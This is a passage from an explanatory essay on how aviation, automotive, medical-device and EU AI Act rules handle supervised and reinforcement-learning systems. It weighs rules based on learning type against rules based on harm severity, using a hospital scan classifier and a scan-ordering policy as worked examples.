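According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the paper's opening chapters, EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learned system. Developers instead have to define the conditions in which it may operate and show that it works within them. The essay also describes a "net safety benefit", by which the developer of a system that makes flying safer overall may be able to meet a standard one level lower, though never where a failure could be catastrophic. The second paper allowed no such reduction inside a learned component. The change could help an RL system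 that prevents more accidents than it causes, but its developer would first need good evidence of both numbers.

### Cars, medical devices and the EU AI Act

Carmakers follow ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles. They grade each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. The grade determines how strict the development process must be, whatever kind of software the carmaker uses.

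Learned components are difficult to assess under ISO 26262 because the standard relies on engineers checking software against a specification. In a 2017 analysis, Rick Salay and colleagues pointed out that a training set is necessarily incomplete as a specification. They proposed changes to the standard to accommodate machine learning. They also advised against using a single network for everything from camera to steering, because the standard assumes a stable arrangement of components that engineers can check separately, which such a network lacks. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, supplements ISO 26262 with guidance on AI in vehicles, including how to manage datasets.

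In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. The plan lists the changes the developer intends to make to the model, explains how the developer will collect data, retrain and test, and assesses the benefits and risks. The developer can then make those changes without a new application, provided that it follows the plan. The maker of the hospital's classifier might plan to add scans from new machines each year, and to release an update only if it misses no more pneumonia cases than the previous version on a fresh test set.

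Such a plan suits this kind of retraining well because the maker can test the new version before any patient depends on it. Writing one is harder for a scan-ordering policy that learns by trying different orders on patients. Testing after training can keep a bad policy from reaching future patients, but it can't protect the patients involved in the training, so the plan would also have to limit what the policy may try on them. Even for the classifier, the new records have to include patients whom the old version cleared.

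The EU AI Act bases its duties mainly on what a system is used for. Developers of "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and hiring tools, must make them appropriately accurate and robust, and state their accuracy in the instructions. They must also guard against poisoned training data and adversarial examples. If a system keeps learning after release, they must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs.

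The wording of this last duty doesn't cover every feedback loop. A frozen policy's actions can lead it into unfamiliar situations even though it is no longer learning, so that case would have to fall under the general duty of robustness. The Act's rules on data also fit supervised learning best. They require datasets to be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, criteria that closely resemble the four questions in AMLAS. A developer who trains a policy in a simulator has to work out what those criteria mean for a program that generates situations, as Imrie and colleagues did.

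Under the original timetable, these duties would have applied from August 2026 to the uses listed in the Act, and from August 2027 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. For aviation, EASA instead writes the Act's requirements into its own rules.

### Should rules follow the learning or the harm?

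The best argument for setting different rules for each type of learning is that they need different evidence of safety. A test set of labelled pictures can support a claim about a classifier, but not about a policy whose actions affect its later inputs. Ribeiro, an aerospace researcher at Delft University of Technology, argues that RL is harder to certify because its actions are often unpredictable. Ribeiro adds that RL systems usually rely on deep networks, whose decisions depend on many weights in combinations that people struggle to interpret. This second point applies equally to supervised networks. The National Academies note more specifically that controllers trained by RL can be highly effective and still become unstable and crash.

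Rules that cover only the finished product can also fail to prevent harm during training. Such harm is a serious concern for a robot that learns among people, but a minor one for a classifier that learns from archived data.

Rules based on a system's use focus effort where people could get hurt. Under EASA's second paper, the developer of a supervised system that helps pilots find a runway had guidance to follow, but the developer of an RL system that suggests radio frequencies had none, even though the RL system's mistakes would probably do less damage. US aviation regulators have worked more from individual applications. This lets a developer propose a low-risk system without waiting for guidance on its kind of learning, but it gives other developers less notice of the evidence they will need.

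Learning type can also be a poor guide to how a system behaves. A driving program that copies a human expert is supervised, but its small errors can lead it into situations the expert never faced, as an RL policy's can. Many other systems mix the types, as the COVID-19 classifier built on PubMedCLIP did. Whether such a system counts as supervised or unsupervised matters a good deal under EASA's limits, though EASA acknowledges that the boundaries between types are not sharp.

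The National Academies propose organising development around scenarios. Engineers list the situations a system will face, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing, and set stricter error limits where mistakes would do more harm. This approach doesn't depend on how the system learned, but it can require a lot of testing. If each of 50 scenarios has a limit of 1 failure in 10,000, the developer needs 1.5 million test cases without a failure. The developer also has to assume that the scenarios cover the ways real conditions can vary, which nobody can fully check before the system is in use.

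The two approaches can be combined because they serve different purposes. The severity of the harm should determine how rare a failure has to be. How the system learns, and whether its outputs change its later inputs, should determine what counts as evidence. Engineers already divide standards in a similar way, with some covering a technology in any industry and others covering a single industry.

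In the hospital, the limit of 1 missed pneumonia in 100 could apply to both the classifier and the scan-ordering policy. The classifier's developer could test it on 300 archived scans of patients with the disease. The policy's developer would need 300 such patients followed from the first order to the final diagnosis. The archive can't supply them because it records only what happened after the scans doctors chose. The developer would have to use a simulator and show that it matches real patients, or run a trial in which a doctor can overrule any order. Such a trial would at first measure the policy and the doctor together, so the hospital would need further evidence before letting the policy order scans alone.
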